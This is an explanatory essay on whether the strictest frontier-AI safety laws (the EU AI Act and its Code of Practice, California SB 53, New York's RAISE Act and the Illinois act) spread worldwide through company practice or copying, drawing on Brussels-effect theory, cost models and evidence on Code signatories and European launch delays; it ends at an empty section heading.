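# When the Strictest Safety Rule Becomes the Global Default for Frontier AI Models

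## What it means for the strictest rule to become the default

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies train such models, and they tend to sell access worldwide, under laws that differ from place to place. These companies have had safety duties under European Union law since August 2025 and under California law since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Most other governments have no law of this kind.

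A developer with customers in the EU, California, Illinois and fifty other places can therefore keep several safety processes, each fitted to one law, or run a single process for everybody. A single process has to satisfy the most demanding law that applies to the company, so customers in a country with no frontier AI law also get a model that has gone through the tests and paperwork that a foreign law requires. It is hard to say whether this makes frontier models safer or mainly focuses developers on the hazards that the leading lawmakers happened to list.

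Under a *strictest-rule default*, developers everywhere follow the most demanding jurisdiction's requirements, even where no law obliges them to. This can happen through *de facto spread*, when companies apply a rule outside the jurisdiction that made it, or through *de jure spread*, when other governments write the rule into their own law. Both are called the Brussels effect when the rule comes from the EU. An older term for the spread of stricter rules, the California effect, comes from that state's vehicle emission standards.

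New York's law is an example of de jure spread. The governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its entire text was replaced with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise, in which California's wording replaced much of the bill but several of New York's own provisions survived. The law firm Davis Polk notes in *New York Joins California in Regulating the Development of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version softens the original requirements. Copying another state's law can therefore weaken a bill even as it spreads the copied rule.

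De facto spread is harder to establish from statutes. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models in those states and nationwide. The lawyers infer this from how companies sell their models, which doesn't establish what developers actually did.

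A *named risk* is a hazard that a rule lists or defines, so that developers must assess it and document their findings. Help with making a biological weapon is a named risk in the EU and in all three states. Developers may study other hazards too, but usually under less legal pressure. When a rule spreads, its list of named risks spreads too, so a choice that legislators made for one market starts to shape safety work for users everywhere.

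### The four laws

The table's EU entries follow the *General FAQ* on general-purpose models and the fines clause, *Article 101*, both published by the European Commission. The state entries follow the statutes: AGORA's archive copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Starting dates for California and Illinois come from a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model, and their number is a rough measure of the model's scale.

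| Law | Dates | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Any company, wherever its seat, that places such a model on the EU market; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
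| California SB 53 | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Final version signed 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
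| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU law has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, have heavier duties. The Commission presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold it is reviewing, according to its page on *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It can also designate a model below the threshold, and a provider above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

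The law states the heavier duties in only a few lines. *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires providers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion. The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the EU's AI Office published on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) stresses that a company that declines to sign is still bound by the Act and must show another way of complying.

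The safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits each signatory to giving the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. In the report, the company must justify accepting the remaining risks, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office sees the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company must normally update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

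Until August 2026 no one could enforce any of this. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and, in serious cases, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". The firm also notes that the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed its main rules for high-risk systems but did not change the August date.

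The three state laws share a template. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do about it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of a listed kind could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from *internal deployment*, its own use of a model inside the company.

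Under this template, the developer writes much of the standard itself. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company chooses the thresholds in it. Two firms that fully comply with SB 53 may hold themselves to quite different levels of caution, and the firm that promises more has more commitments it can be fined for breaking.

China also regulates generative AI strictly, but mainly as content: what a public service may produce, and how the provider must label it.

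### Why "strictest" is not a single ranking

These laws are hard to rank from lax to strict, even the two most similar ones, New York's and California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, and New York's financial regulator can add reporting requirements by regulation. But New York's law, as Davis Polk points out, has no protection for whistleblowers, while California's has a detailed one. Someone who cares most about quick reports will call New York's law stricter, but someone who thinks insiders are the best source of bad news will disagree.

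The strictest rule is not necessarily the one with the largest fine. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, 200 times the largest single fine that New York or Illinois can impose. But a fine is only what a company risks if it is caught breaking a rule, and a vague rule with a large fine may change its behavior less than a precise rule with a small one.

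Which rule is strictest can vary even within one dimension, such as the deadline for reporting an incident. Signatories of the Code have two days if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and 15 days if it seriously harms someone's health, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Illinois allows 72 hours for any critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The EU deadline is therefore shorter for a power cut but longer for an injury. Illinois usually won't count a power cut as an incident at all if it hurts nobody and costs less than a billion dollars.

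The table illustrates the general point with scores for the EU (the Act together with the Code), California and Illinois on four kinds of demand, from 1 (lightest) to 3 (heaviest). The scores are rough judgments, and another reader could reasonably change some of them by a point.

| Demand | EU | California | Illinois from 2028 | Firm obeying all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size at which safety duties begin | 3 (10^25 operations) | 1 (10^26) | 1 (10^26) | 3 |
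| Risk documents at release | 3 (full report to the regulator) | 1 (public summaries) | 2 (public summaries, machine-readable) | 3 |
| Reporting an injury, danger now past | 1 (15 days) | 1 (15 days) | 3 (72 hours) | 3 |
| Outside checks | 2 (external evaluators test the model, with exceptions) | 1 (developer describes its own practice) | 3 (yearly independent audit of compliance) | 3 |
| Sum | 9 | 4 | 9 | 12 |

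The EU and Illinois tie at nine when the four demands count equally, but they score differently on the individual demands, so other weights can put either one ahead. The tie is therefore almost no help in deciding which regime is strictest. If *w1* to *w4* are the weights of the four rows, from top to bottom, the EU ranks ahead of Illinois exactly when 2*w1* + *w2* is greater than 2*w3* + *w4*. Putting more weight on reach and documents favors the EU, while putting more on speed and audits favors Illinois.

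The firm in the last column doesn't need weights, because it must meet the highest demand in every row. If *s(r, j)* is the score of regime *r* on demand *j*, the firm has to reach the maximum of *s(r, j)* over all regimes *r*, separately for each *j*. A regime is strictest outright only if it has the maximum score in every row, and none does here. The firm scores 12, higher than any regime that a legislature voted for. If developers choose one process for the world, the standard that spreads may be a composite that nobody designed or assessed as a whole.

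California looks like the laggard in this table, but that depends on which rows are in it. Add one for what an employee can do after retaliation and the picture changes. Under SB 53 an employee who wins in court can recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The Illinois Act forbids retaliation too, but the Act itself has no such provisions. (Davis Wright Tremaine treats the anonymous channel for internal complaints as an Illinois improvement on California. California's statute already requires one.)

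Following the strictest version of each rule also works only if doing so satisfies the weaker versions. This is true of deadlines, since a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. It is less true of outside checks, because an evaluator tests the model while an auditor tests the company's compliance, and the firm has to pay for both. Some rules directly conflict, such as when one government requires a model to answer a question and another forbids the answer. No single version of the model can obey both, so the developer has to offer different versions or leave a market.

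A company may follow the strictest rule worldwide on testing but only locally on reporting, which affects how to look for the rule's spread. A safety test done before release benefits the model's users everywhere, whereas a developer can file an incident report with an Illinois agency without telling anyone in Japan. The composite also changes as rules take effect. In December 2026, the New York and Illinois deadlines do not yet bind anyone, and the Illinois audit is more than a year away.

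### What the evidence has to answer

Suppose that a strict rule does become the default. People who welcome this often run three claims together, and each needs its own evidence.

A rule has spread if developers changed what they do in places where it does not apply, or if other governments adopted it. A published framework is some evidence of this, but weak evidence if the company had one before the law. According to the New York State Senate text, major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. A rule that writes down what companies were already doing can appear to have spread worldwide on the day it passes.

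A rule can reach every developer and still do little to reduce the harm it names, if developers produce the required documents and change nothing else. Its effect on harm is especially hard to check for frontier models, because the harms in question are rare and very large, and a year without a catastrophe is roughly what one would expect whether or not the rule works. Researchers have to rely on intermediate signs, such as delayed releases or better safeguards, whereas in older fields such as vehicle emissions and chemicals they can measure the pollutant itself.

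The rule reduces total harm only if *N* + *U* falls, where *N* is the expected harm from the risks it names and *U* is the expected harm from everything else. Suppose *N* drops by 10 units, but *U* rises because the developer moved staff away from hazards the rule leaves out. If *U* rises by 4, total harm still falls by 6. If *U* rises by 12, total harm increases by 2, even though every compliance report shows an improvement. *U* can also fall, for instance when security measures built against one named threat stop several others. The logic of the rule doesn't determine whether *U* rises or falls. As the rule spreads, its effect is multiplied in either case, because every developer that follows it allocates effort the same way.

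## How a strict rule spreads beyond its own jurisdiction

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the California effect, arguing that trade can make rules stricter. He was answering the fear that open markets cause a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. Delaware is the usual American example of such a race. A company can incorporate in any state and operate in all of them, so states competed for incorporation fees by relaxing their company law, and Delaware won. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) restates Vogel's argument and reviews the research that followed it.

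Strict rules in a rich market can spread because foreign companies must redesign their products to sell there. Making everything to the same design is then often cheaper, and the companies have a reason to want the strict rule at home too, where it would burden competitors that have not adapted. They may lobby for it alongside environmental groups. Vogel calls such allies "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the preachers and smugglers who both gained from bans on alcohol.

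According to Vogel and Kagan, a strict rule is most likely to spread abroad when the strict market is large compared with the exporting country's own, when that country depends on it for exports, and when adapting costs little compared with the value of access. Princen, one of the researchers they review, compared two European import bans. A ban on fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps led Canada, and to a lesser extent the United States, to tighten their rules, which was fairly cheap. A ban on hormone-treated beef closed an important export market but did not change American rules, because compliance would have been expensive.

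They add that strict rules about a product spread more easily than strict rules about how a company makes it. Another researcher, Scharpf, pointed out that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so foreign mills have no reason to adopt a strict country's furnace rules.

Frontier AI law often regulates what the developer does, such as whether it guards the model against theft or reports its accidents. These rules can spread even though users can't tell from a model's answers whether the developer follows them. The fur ban also regulated production, and it spread because Europe made access to its market depend on compliance. The EU AI Act works the same way. Some precautions are also hard to confine to one market. If a developer runs the same model in data centers on three continents, guarding only the European copy would achieve little, because a thief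 could steal one of the others.

### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European version of this process in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which sets out the conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules become global through markets alone. She expanded the theory into a book in 2020. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the article, also explains the conditions and gives examples.

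The strict jurisdiction needs a large market. Its influence on a company depends on how much the company sells there compared with its sales at home and elsewhere. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers because they sold almost no cars in the EU. Japanese and Korean carmakers had large European sales, and they adapted.

The jurisdiction also needs *regulatory capacity*, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Without that capacity, companies can sell in its market and ignore its rules. For frontier models, the EU had only part of this capacity until August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

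*Strict standards* matter because a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too. A government that prefers lax rules therefore can't free its exporters from a strict foreign rule by passing a lax one. It could replace the foreign rule only with an even stricter one, which it doesn't want. Bradford also foresaw that regulators who are strict on different points could together produce a composite standard, like the one frontier developers now face.

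To spread, a strict rule must apply to *inelastic targets*, people or things that can't easily move away. A bank can shift its trading to another city to avoid a tax, but consumers rarely leave Europe because of a product rule. A frontier developer could move its training runs out of Europe, but the EU's duties would still apply if it placed a model on the European market.

When these four conditions hold, foreign companies will comply in the strict market. They will follow the same rule elsewhere only if their product or conduct is *non-divisible*, meaning that keeping different standards in different markets is impossible or too expensive. The reason can be legal. In 2001 the EU blocked a $42 billion merger between General Electric and Honeywell that American authorities had already cleared, and two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. The reason can also be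 technical, as when Google could not isolate its European data from the rest, or economic. An American farmer who wants to sell conventional crops to Europe and genetically modified ones at home needs separate fields, machinery and storage, so some farmers grew only what the EU had approved.

Many products and practices are easily divisible, meaning that a company can follow different rules in different markets. Film distributors sell DVDs with regional codes, and an employer can pay different minimum wages in different countries. Bradford even counts vehicle emission standards as divisible, though the older "California effect" is named after that state's car rules. New technology can also make previously indivisible products or practices divisible.

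### When one version is cheaper than two

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turn non-divisibility into a comparison of costs. A company that sells only the strict version may lose some customers in lax markets, and it pays the running costs of compliance for the customers it keeps. A company that sells two versions has to maintain both, work out which customer should get which, and often prepare separate paperwork. Some of these costs grow with the number of customers and others do not. In simplified form, the company applies the strict version worldwide if

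*F* > *c* × *q*

where *F* is the yearly fixed cost of keeping a second, laxer version; *c* is the yearly cost per customer of using the strict version in lax markets, including lost revenue; and *q* is the number of customers in those markets. The cost of developing the strict version is on neither side, because the company must pay it anyway to sell in the strict market.

The table applies the formula to three kinds of AI requirement for a developer that trains one new model a year and has 100 million customers in lax markets. All the numbers are invented.

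| Requirement | *F* | *c* | *c* × *q* | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave dangerous biology texts out of the training data | $500 million, for a second training run | $1 | $100 million | Sells the strict version everywhere |
| Filter out dangerous requests when people use the model | $2 million, for a switch that works by country | $0.50 | $50 million | Runs the filter only in the strict market |
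| Write a detailed risk report | $1 million, for a second, shorter report | $0 | $0 | Uses one report everywhere |

Only the requirements in the top and bottom rows spread by themselves. The training requirement would stop spreading if the strict version cost more than $5 per customer (*F*/*q*), or if the cost stayed at $1 but the number of customers in lax markets rose above 500 million. A strict jurisdiction therefore loses influence as the rest of the world's market grows, even if its own market does not shrink.

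Siegmann and Anderljung call the point at which two versions separate a "fork", and they expect early forks to cost the most. They cite an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $4.6 million to train, and research showing that the computation used to train leading models had been doubling roughly every six months. Late forks can be very cheap. When Europe tightened its rules on driver assistance, Tesla reduced Autopilot's functions there with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

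Better engineering can let a developer fork its model late in development instead of early. Suppose researchers find a way to remove dangerous biology from a finished model for $5 million. The developer can then train one model, keep the full version for lax markets and sell the cleaned version in Europe. *F* falls from $500 million to $5 million. The requirement stops spreading because selling the strict version everywhere would cost $100 million. Progress in safety techniques can therefore make a rule both cheaper to obey and easier to confine to the jurisdiction that made it.

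The filter is a more worrying case because it may be what stops a user from getting help with a weapon. A filter that works only for European accounts does little to protect Europeans from a weapon built elsewhere. In the example, the developer keeps the filter on worldwide only if it costs less than two cents per customer, so the result depends almost entirely on *c*, which is hard to estimate. A filter uses computing time and annoys people whose harmless questions it blocks, but switching it off abroad can also hurt the developer. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that customers may punish a double standard, as Nestlé found when critics accused it of selling more hazardous products in poorer countries. They also suggest that a company that discovers a fault through European monitoring may have to fix it in America, because a US court could hold that the company knew about it. If customers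 value the safer product enough, *c* is negative and the filter spreads even though a second version would be cheap.

When a rule requires documents, the formula predicts that the work behind them will spread to other jurisdictions. People there may still not see the documents, since a developer has little reason to send its report to a regulator that has not asked for it.

All this assumes that the company stays in the strict market. Suppose its European business earns *M* a year before the new costs, and that complying there costs *S*. If the lax markets have no rules of their own, the company stays only if

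*M* > *S* + the smaller of *F* and *c* × *q*

because it will choose the cheaper way of serving everyone else. For the training requirement, let *S* be $50 million. The total is then $150 million, since selling the strict version everywhere costs $100 million and a second training run costs $500 million. A company that earns $800 million in Europe stays and sells the strict version worldwide. One that earns $90 million leaves, or delays its European launch until compliance gets cheaper. Its customers elsewhere get the lax version, and the rule has no effect on them at all.

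### How other governments come to copy a rule

Companies that already comply with a rule can also help it spread through legislation. An exporter that has adapted its whole production to a foreign rule loses nothing if its own government adopts the same rule, while its domestic competitors face a new expense. Bradford notes that a company that sells only at home has the opposite interest. It gains when the exporter takes on extra costs voluntarily, so it will resist a law that imposes them on everyone.

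This motive is probably weaker for frontier models than for chemicals or cars. Nearly every developer large enough to fall under the state laws already sells worldwide, so there are few rivals that sell only domestically to burden. A better reason for large developers to want identical laws is to avoid preparing slightly different paperwork for each state.

The evidence for the lobbying route is also uneven. Siegmann and Anderljung found that it was common for American and Californian rules, but they found only one EU regulation shown to have spread this way, a scheme for environmental management and auditing. They describe three other routes: governments may copy a rule because they expect it to suit their own goals, or the EU may promote it in international bodies or make trade depend on it.

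Copying another jurisdiction's law appeals to legislators because it saves them drafting work and gives them definitions that companies already know. Some governments wait to see whether the original law works, but others copy it before anyone can tell, as New York did less than three months after California's law took effect.

A law can also be widely copied and still change little. More than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, although the directive had led to little litigation even in the EU.

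### What researchers predicted for AI in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. They assessed the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, which mainly regulated "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices. They tentatively concluded that companies would apply parts of the Act outside Europe and that other governments would copy parts of it.

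Their reasons were largely those in the formula. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market for AI, enough to keep large companies from leaving. They also gave weight to the structure of the industry, which Bradford had not treated as a condition. A few multinational companies dominated AI, and such companies can more easily settle on the same approach to compliance. Google and Facebook, for example, had both applied an EU code on online hate speech worldwide. By contrast, European rules for metals had not spread, because metal producers mostly sold within their own regions.

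The forecast differed by type of requirement. It predicted that duties on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity would spread, because most of the cost is fixed or because compliance changes the underlying system. A study for the Commission had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year, which is very little for a large developer. The forecast predicted less spread for the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, since a website can show that notice only to Europeans. It also predicted that outright bans would rarely spread, because a company can keep a banned product off the European market.

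They were less sure about foundation models, the general-purpose systems from which other companies build products. The draft Act placed no duties on these models. The effect would have had to come through customers who needed a compliant model for a high-risk use, and a developer could avoid that pressure by forbidding such uses, as OpenAI did for some uses of GPT-3. The final Act regulates these models directly, so what frontier developers do now is better evidence about the reasoning behind the forecast than about the forecast itself.

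They thought the Chinese government was more likely than the US federal government to copy EU rules, and that American states, especially California, might plausibly do so. They did not expect American rules to displace European ones, because they thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU. An Illinois law that is stricter than the EU's on some points already complicates that prediction.

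Similar laws alone don't confirm the forecast, because, as Siegmann and Anderljung warn, two governments may pass similar rules in response to the same problem without either copying the other. For companies, the most useful evidence would be a requirement that they could cheaply have limited to Europe but applied everywhere anyway, or the reverse.

### Which conditions critics dispute

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, the political scientist Ben Crum (2025) doubts that AI meets the condition of non-divisibility. Crum argues that internet platforms are hard to divide because they depend on worldwide networks of users, whereas AI applications work more like plug-ins. A customer can replace one model with another, and a provider can adapt its product for each country. Crum also expects the AI market to be more fragmented than the platform market, with many intermediaries and government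 buyers.

This is a good argument about applications, and it matches the formula's prediction for filters. It is less convincing for anything a developer sets during training, since thousands of applications may depend on the same model. Crum also argues that AI companies want regulation because it helps customers trust their products. If so, *c* is lower, which makes a strict rule more likely to spread.

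Crum also objects that the AI Act is not clear enough to copy easily, because it mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the actual standards for later. Crum therefore prefers a theory called experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertainty try different approaches, watch one another's results and borrow selectively. No jurisdiction sets the rule for the rest, and the EU learns from others as much as it teaches them.

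The American states are a partial counterexample. California's law is also largely procedural, since each developer writes its own safety framework, yet New York and Illinois both passed similar laws within a year. A procedural law may even be easier to copy, because legislators don't have to decide how safe a model must be. But New York and Illinois each changed California's template, and Illinois added audits, which looks more like the selective borrowing Crum describes than like a single rule becoming the default. Experimentalism also requires governments to learn from results, however, and neither state had much time to observe any.

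In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, the legal scholar Marco Almada (2025) questions whether the Act meets the condition of strictness. He points out that the EU has only limited powers over fundamental rights, so other countries may regulate AI more strictly in that area. A company that follows the AI Act would then still break their laws. Almada also expects some governments to lack the experts needed to apply such a law, and others to avoid European legal models on purpose. He warns that if many countries adopt the same concepts, the result could be "regulatory monocultures", in which one technical or social change makes all their laws outdated at once.

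Young (2022) argues more generally in *Wrestling Referees* that Bradford's theory explains only some of the EU's influence well, and that people too often assume it applies everywhere.

In the most recent reworking of the theory, *Reconceptualising the Brussels Effect* (*Journal of Common Market Studies*, 2026), Ylönen objects that Bradford describes influence as flowing only outward from the EU, while companies and foreign governments also push back. In a shorter account, *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy*, Ylönen considers which of the five conditions outsiders can weaken. They can do almost nothing to change the size of the European market or move its consumers elsewhere. But they can weaken regulatory capacity by hiring away skilled officials or flooding lawmakers with misleading advice, and strictness by challenging rules in court. They can also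 undermine non-divisibility through trade and other policies. For instance, a government that punished its companies for applying European rules at home would raise *c* and give them a reason to keep two versions.

The AI Act shows signs of such pressure. Crum reports that objections from the Trump administration and complaints from European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing the Act's implementation. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, the part of the Act that Siegmann and Anderljung had mostly assessed, while the duties for frontier models went ahead.

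Ylönen also describes a "modified de facto effect", in which companies lobby other governments for laws that look European but contain weaker duties. These companies want the familiar form because it keeps their paperwork simple, but they want to avoid the full cost, whereas Bradford's exporter wants its competitors to face the same costs it does. Both would publicly support copying the rule, so a developer's endorsement of a new law reveals little until someone compares that law with the European one duty by duty.

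## How far frontier developers and other governments have followed the strictest rules

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Most large Western developers accepted the EU's Code of Practice within weeks of its publication. Euronews reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025), but *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists only 21 that accepted all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. These 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral.

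xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign anything. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes beyond the Act, according to TechTarget. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are also missing from the list.

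A signature is fairly weak evidence that a rule has spread. The Act binds these companies in Europe whether they sign or not, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that cared only about its European business would have had good reasons to sign.

### What reaches users outside Europe

Researchers disagree about whether the Code changes what a customer in Brazil or Japan gets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both positions. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easier to divide by market than data protection was. Companies rebuilt their storage and processing systems to obey the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and keeping a weaker system for other markets then made no economic sense. An AI provider can use the same trained model everywhere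 and change the documents around it, giving Europeans full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customising models for each market would be so expensive that the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for its signatories.

Christoph and Iradukunda mostly address different things. Christoph is persuasive on documents and Iradukunda on training and testing. Christoph also allows an exception for frontier models if the rules come to require changes to the model. Neither settles what happens to safeguards that a company adds after training and could switch off country by country.

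Company announcements are consistent with this division. Anthropic said that future Claude models will mark the text they write with a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect, to comply with the AI Act. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) describes the watermark as a feature of the models and doesn't mention a European version. A developer could probably limit a watermark to European accounts easily, so if Anthropic does apply it everywhere, that is good evidence of de facto spread, though of a measure that does little about catastrophic risk. A compliance expert told Axios that watermarks can also help a company defend itself in court, which would be a reason to keep them on in America.

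OpenAI's approach is harder to interpret. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026 the company outlined how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code. This suggests that OpenAI has a single safety process, which it explains to each regulator in turn. But a company could publish the same explanation whether the Code had changed its process or merely described it.

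The same difficulty affects the published safety frameworks. A developer's framework for testing a model before release will normally cover the model wherever it is later sold, so its scope would probably be worldwide even if no law had required it.

The training data summaries the Act requires are a clearer example of work done for one regulator. They are public worldwide but can be hard to find. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports a search by the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and the researchers found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. They graded 38 of the 39 summaries, giving most a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled,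 although the official template calls for them. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the researchers allow that one summary might legally cover both if the models are similar enough.

Privacy policies also differ by region. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supporting documents from 11 language-model providers in five countries, up to August 2025. OpenAI, for example, had a separate policy for Europe. The researchers found 3,463 changed sentences between successive versions, concentrated in the sections on data collection and in those written for particular countries or audiences.

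Providers often changed their policies when they launched a product. They also responded to regulators, but usually later. Italy's data protection authority, for instance, fined OpenAI €15 million partly because its policy had not adequately explained its use of personal data. Copying a privacy policy across countries costs almost nothing, but so does adding a second one, and twenty years of privacy law have not produced a single text used worldwide.

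### Companies that cite the AI Act

The broadest data on companies come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined the public disclosures of 2,973 companies worldwide. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based".

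That caution is justified, because the 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, refer to the Act. About 96 of these 205 are outside the EU, which is roughly 3% of the whole sample. About 34 of the non-EU companies (35%) are from the United States, and nearly 40% are information technology firms.

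The Act covers foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU, and many of the companies citing it sell there, so some of them may be describing a law that binds them. Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a foreign headquarters doesn't establish that.

For most companies in the sample, the relevant parts of the Act are the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. The EU has postponed the main ones to December 2027 and August 2028, so a company that cites the Act today may be describing what it plans to do, not what it does now. Practice looks weaker than the citations suggest. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide have a policy that requires a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do the review. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check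 whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

Some evidence points the other way. Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. The Act may have caused this, or companies with large compliance departments may be more likely both to cite foreign laws and to have good governance. Data from a single point in time can't separate these explanations. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, welcomes the figures but warns that "influence is not the same as impact". It would judge the Act by whether people can challenge harmful decisions.

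Counting citations can also miss a regulation's influence. Tao and colleagues found that providers sometimes replace the name of a specific regulation with a broader phrase. A company that did this would drop out of the count even if its practices stayed the same.

### Late launches in Europe

A company that dislikes a strict rule can launch its product later where the rule applies, or not launch it there at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measures how often this happened. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares their launch dates in the EU and UK with those in the United States.

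The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 cases. Nine others had different main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Some releases seem to be counted twice among the 68 because they were affected in both markets.

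Data protection law was the main legal barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video faced more trouble than text products. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of their data, and no one could enforce them then. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

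The UK is a useful comparison because its data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's. The researchers think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. If they are right, jurisdictions with nearly the same legal text can put quite different pressure on companies, so comparing statutes isn't enough to identify the strictest rule.

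These delays have been modest for the most capable models. Among models that led Epoch AI's capability index, the longest delay in Europe was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but software developers there could use the model from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not hold back any publicly released model from Europe. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, nevertheless said that policymakers should consider delays when designing AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

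A delayed European launch is evidence that a company isn't applying Europe's rules worldwide, because users elsewhere get the product before the company has satisfied European regulators. A simultaneous launch is weaker evidence that the company applies those rules everywhere, since it may have launched two versions on the same day.

### Why Europe waited for Mythos

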